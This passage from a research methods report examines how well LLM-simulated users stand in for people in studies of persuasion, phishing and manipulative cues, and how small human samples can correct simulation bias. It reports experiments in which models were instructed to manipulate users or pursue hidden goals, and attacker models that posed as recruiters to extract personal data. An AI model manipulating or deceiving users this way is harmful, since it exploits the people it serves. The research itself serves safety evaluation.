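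A simulated user's behaviour depends heavily on the instructions researchers write for it. Akbulut and colleagues assigned each simulated user low or high expertise and low or high resistance. The instructions for low expertise and low resistance describe someone who tends to accept the AI's advice. When that user accepts the advice, this mainly shows that the model playing the user can follow instructions.

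### Simulated phishing victims

In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used one model to play the victims and another to play the attackers. The victim model's instructions described each victim's personality in ordinary language, based on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The attacker model posed as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and tried to get personal details, financial information or intellectual property. The researchers generated 900 of these conversations, plus 450 harmless ones for comparison.

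Two people then rated how successful each attack was, on a scale from 1 to 3. They and a model judge agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80. This shows that they could recognise when a simulated victim had given in, but not that a real person would have done the same.

Kumarage and colleagues compared their results with published research on personality instead of testing the attacks on people. Their highly conscientious simulated victims were more vulnerable, which they say fits evidence that conscientious people follow rules and instructions. But they also cite research linking low conscientiousness to phishing, so the opposite result would have matched the literature too. Even a clear match would be weak evidence, because the model was probably trained on some of the same research and may have simulated the victims accordingly.

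### Comparing simulated users with the people they imitate

A better test gives a person and a simulated user the same material and compares their answers. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues did this with 391 people in the UK in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026). The participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments on each subject and rated the statements again. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the subject and real initial stance.

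Five of the six models gave answers that were not significantly higher or lower than people's on average, but they were often wrong about individuals. GPT-5-Mini's average answer was 0.01 points from the human average, but its typical error for one person was 0.82 points. Across the six models, the typical error ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points.

The models mostly gave too many neutral final answers and too few extreme ones. They also changed their stances more often than people did, though by smaller amounts. They couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing, and the correlations between their rankings and the participants' were between −0.04 and 0.02.

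The failure to rank comments is the most worrying of these for trigger scores, which are meant to compare messages. The test was hard because the participants disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing. But the models were much more consistent about which comments they preferred, so an experiment on simulated users could find a clear winner among messages that people don't rank in any consistent order.

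Models can also react to wording that makes no difference to people. Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form. For basic income, Gemini-3-Flash lowered its support by 0.54 points when the statement favoured the policy and by 0.05 when the statement opposed it. People lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Experiments on triggers also compare different wordings, so this error could easily be mistaken for the effect of a trigger.

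Pohl and colleagues tested three models without the demographic details and personality scores, and leaving these out made no consistent difference. The initial stance did matter, as all six models failed to reproduce the final stances when they had to guess it. Researchers who want to simulate belief change therefore still have to survey people first. For a phishing email, the equivalent of an initial stance might be whether the reader is expecting a new bank card, which a persona seldom includes.

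*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from 12 models playing 341 participants from an earlier experiment. The models' initial beliefs were wrong, and they generally changed their beliefs more than people did. After seeing other people's opinions, 11 of the 12 moved towards them more consistently than the participants had, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. Seeing what others think is a form of social proof, so an experiment on such models would probably exaggerate that principle's effect.

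### Emotional appeals and credibility

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compares how models and people respond to different kinds of appeal. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions and mark any reply that changes their mind. Eight models played the people who wrote the posts. The study paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one, so half of the replies had changed someone's mind.

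The 60 or so replies that relied only on emotion had persuaded 41.7% of the people but persuaded the models 24.3% of the time, though the size of this gap is uncertain with so few replies. About 900 replies combined argument, emotion and credibility, such as personal experience or expertise. These had persuaded 57.1% of the people and persuaded the models 65.9% of the time. Credibility alone had similarly low success with people and models, so the models seem to overrate it mainly when it is combined with other appeals.

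A trigger score fitted to these models would probably overweight authority and underweight fear or guilt. A company that used it to choose which chatbot messages to review might miss some that appeal to fear or guilt.

The results also depend on how researchers phrase the task. All eight models judged fewer replies persuasive when they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers than when they played the poster. Based on the published error rates, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged about 80% of replies persuasive when playing the poster and about 20% when observing, while the true figure was 50%. Switching to the observer role also reduced the success rate of replies containing arguments by more percentage points than that of replies without them, so it changed the apparent effects of different appeals as well as the average.

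The models in these comparisons are no longer the best available. Newer ones may do better, but greater general ability won't necessarily fix the problem. In Pohl and colleagues' study, larger models within a family usually made smaller errors, yet GPT-5.2 was less accurate than the lightweight Gemini-3-Flash.

### Simulating the beliefs behind the answers

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes PersuasionTrace, a system that includes a simulated user with an explicit record of its beliefs, which ordinary simulated users lack. The record is a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans might support the belief that social media are making people stupid.

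After each message from the persuader, the simulated user goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It records which beliefs each claim bears on, in which direction, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or credibility.
2. A fixed rule adjusts the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

A model judge then read 50 conversations of each kind and scored how human the target seemed, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian user scored 81.3, real people 80.0, and an ordinary prompted model 64.7. Adding a description of the network, but not the update rule, to the ordinary model's prompt didn't raise its score (64.2).

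The difference between 81.3 and 80.0 could easily be chance, and all the scores depend on a language model's judgement of what human behaviour looks like. Moore and colleagues also compared the simulated users' beliefs with those of 76 people who had discussed one of the subjects. The large advantage in seeming human almost disappeared: on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian user and 0.145 for each of the other two. Using the answers of another participant with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151, so none of the methods was clearly better than the rest.

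A stronger argument for the Bayesian user is how it responds to a bad persuader. Moore and colleagues wrote a script that only repeats that the statement is true, or that it is false. On average, this script moved the ordinary simulated user more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, it raised the user's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5 barely changed it. When the researchers ranked the script against five leading models, it came second with the ordinary user, first with the user that had the network in its prompt, and last with the Bayesian user. They didn't test the script on people, but it is hard to believe it would persuade them better than almost every leading model.

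The Bayesian user has a different problem as a test of triggers, because its designers made each simulated user susceptible to logic, emotion or credibility. An experiment that found credibility persuading the users built to respond to it would only reproduce that assumption. In the 32 human conversations the designers analysed, appeals to credibility were associated with less persuasion, as they were in 750 debates from an earlier study. Those are only correlations, but they are a reason to test the effect of credibility before building the opposite effect into a simulated user.

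### Simulated users and manipulative cues

Measuring how often a model uses manipulative cues might seem to need no people, because the cues are in the model's own messages. But the model is replying to someone, and who that is makes a difference. Akbulut and colleagues measured the rate of cues in conversations about public policy with both real and simulated users:

| The model's instructions | Responses with a cue, real users | Responses with a cue, simulated users |
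|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The rates with simulated users were more than twice as high as with people. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated users probably behaved differently from people in conversation. Two of the four personas had instructions to resist, for example, and a model that meets resistance may try guilt or fear more often. If so, researchers could raise or lower the measured rate by changing the mix of personas.

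The simulation did rank the two sets of instructions correctly. The first set produced 2.9 times as many responses with cues as the second, compared with 3.4 times with real users. A developer could reasonably use simulated conversations to check whether a new version of a model manipulates much more than the last one, but shouldn't report the simulated rate as the rate users will experience.

### When models write, judge and comply

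Language models have almost certainly been trained on many descriptions of Cialdini's principles. A model asked to write a persuasive message may add a deadline because deadlines are supposed to work. A model judge then labels the deadline as scarcity, and a third model, playing the reader, clicks because people do so in stories about phishing. The trigger score then predicts the simulated reader's compliance very well, without any data from people.

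In Sato and colleagues' simulation, a simulated victim rated how likely it was to click on each message, and strategies with higher ratings were more likely to survive and be combined into new ones. Over many rounds, such a process finds messages that work on the simulated victim, but they will work on people only to the extent that people respond the same way.

Using different models for the three roles helps only if they make different mistakes. In the Reddit study, agreement between any two models' judgements (kappa 0.19 to 0.55) was higher than agreement between a model and the people (0.08 to 0.18). The models therefore shared some ways of judging arguments that people didn't. A trigger that works on four different models has weaker support than one that works in four experiments on people.

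A simulated user's opinions can also determine the result. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, when two agents argued for opposite sides, the simulated readers' average beliefs ended close to the opinion the underlying model gave without any discussion. If the side that used more social proof also happened to match the model's opinion, social proof could look effective even if it had contributed nothing.

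Some errors in simulated compliance are harmless, as in this invented example:

| Message | Real people | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 10% | 35% | 35% |
| Authority | 14% | 39% | 50% |
| Fear | 16% | 41% | 36% |

Simulator A's estimates are 25 percentage points too high for every message, but it correctly estimates that authority adds 4 points and fear adds 6. Simulator B's error is just as large for the message with no trigger, but it varies across triggers. As a result, authority looks much more effective than fear, when fear works slightly better. These varying errors bias the coefficients that researchers want to estimate.

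Even with Simulator A's data, a Poisson regression like the bank's would produce the wrong coefficients, because it works with ratios instead of differences. Authority multiplies real compliance by 1.4, but Simulator A's by only about 1.1. The coefficients would be right only if the simulated rates were too high by the same factor for every message.

### Correcting the simulation with a small human sample

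Researchers who can test only a few messages on people can use those results to measure the simulation's error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining many predictions with a few real measurements. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies it to surveys in which models supply most of the answers.

Suppose simulated users comply with 1,000 messages at an average rate of 40%. Researchers take another 100 messages at random from the same source and try them on both simulated users and people. The simulated rate for these is 38% and the real rate is 12%. The correction adds the difference between the two to the first average:

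corrected rate = 0.40 + (0.12 − 0.38) = 0.14

The corrected rate is 14%, compared with 12% from the human data alone. The extra two points come from the simulated users, who complied slightly more with the 1,000 messages than with the 100. This suggests the 100 happened to be a little less persuasive than usual, but only if simulated compliance rises and falls with real compliance.

If it doesn't, the correction mostly adds noise. The variance of the corrected rate is:

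(variance of the simulated rate minus the human rate) / 100 + (variance of the simulated rate) / 1,000

Suppose the rates for individual messages have a standard deviation of 0.10 among people and 0.15 among simulated users, with a correlation of r between the two. The variance of the difference is 0.10² + 0.15² − 2 × r × 0.10 × 0.15. The variance of the human average is 0.10² / 100, or 0.0001. The corrected rate has a smaller variance than the human average only if r is above about 0.83.

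None of the comparisons described above found anything close to that. They measured different things, such as agreement about individual people, so the correlation between average rates for messages could be higher, but researchers shouldn't assume that it is.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, limit the loss by giving the simulation a weight:

corrected rate = 0.12 + weight × (0.40 − 0.38)

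A weight of 1 gives the 14% from before, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The data determine the best weight, which is small when simulated and real compliance have little to do with each other. These are the approximate 95% margins of error for the example, in percentage points:

| Correlation | Human data alone | Unweighted correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.0 | ±3.7 | ±2.0 |
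| 0.3 | ±2.0 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 0.6 | ±2.0 | ±2.5 | ±1.6 |
| 0.9 | ±2.0 | ±1.7 | ±1.0 |

With a correlation of 0.3 and the best weight, the simulated results help about as much as testing nine more messages on people. With a correlation of 0.9, they help about as much as testing 280 more. Both figures are slightly too high because researchers have to estimate the weight from the same 100 messages.

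Small human samples also limit how high the correlation can be. If only 20 people see each message, chance alone makes the measured rates vary by about 7 percentage points, a large part of the 10-point standard deviation in the example. Even a simulator that predicted every message's true rate exactly would correlate at only about 0.7 with the measured rates.

The method also requires the 100 messages to be a random sample of the kind of message researchers want to study. As with a model judge, researchers shouldn't use these messages to write or adjust the instructions.

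### Correcting the effect of each trigger

Subtracting 26 points from every message's simulated rate corrects the average but leaves the differences between messages unchanged, including the wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to correct each trigger's effect separately.

Suppose researchers write 500 pairs of messages that differ only in whether they include a deadline, and the deadline raises simulated compliance by 20 points on average. On another 50 pairs, tested on both simulated users and people, it raises simulated compliance by 19 points and real compliance by 2. The corrected effect is 20 + (2 − 19), or 3 points. This removes the simulator's bias about deadlines but not its bias about authority or guilt, which would need their own human tests.

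The weighted method also works for the coefficients of Poisson and logistic regressions, so researchers could use it on a model like the bank's. They would still need enough human-tested messages that use each principle, and these are hard to get for rarely used principles. The simulation reduces the number of people needed only for principles on which it is fairly accurate.

Running more simulated users doesn't help with this either. A million would give a tiny margin of error, but only for the researchers' measurement of the model.

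### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are useful for testing an experiment before any people take part. They can reveal that a chatbot mentions a deadline in the version that shouldn't have one, or that conversations end before the chatbot makes its request. Researchers can also try out their codebook on the simulated conversations, though they should add some real ones, because simulated conversations may contain far more cues.

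Researchers also need to test their planned analysis. A simple program is better for this than a language model because they can set its compliance rates and so know what the analysis should find. For example, they can write a program that complies with 12% of messages that have a deadline and 10% of those that don't, then check how often the analysis finds the difference.

Simulated users can also help researchers choose which messages to test on people when looking for the most dangerous ones, even if the simulations are not very accurate. Suppose the correlation between simulated and real compliance is 0.3, with the same standard deviations as before, and real compliance averages 12%. If researchers pick the 100 messages out of 1,000 with the highest simulated compliance, real compliance with those will average about 17%.

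Researchers can't then use those 100 messages for the correction, because they aren't a random sample. The simulated rate for those messages would average about 66%, so the corrected rate for all the messages would be 0.40 + (0.17 − 0.66), or −9%.

Choosing messages this way will also miss some that work on people but not on models. The Reddit results suggest that purely emotional appeals may be among them. A safety team should therefore also test some of the rejected messages on people, and shouldn't treat a simulated user's refusal as evidence that a message is harmless.

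Moore and colleagues warn that a realistic simulated target could help someone develop more effective manipulation. When a request is too harmful to test on people, researchers also have no human sample with which to correct the simulated results. They can still test whether a chatbot would make the request, but they have to estimate how many people would agree by extrapolating from milder requests. That estimate is much more uncertain than the simulated rate makes it appear.
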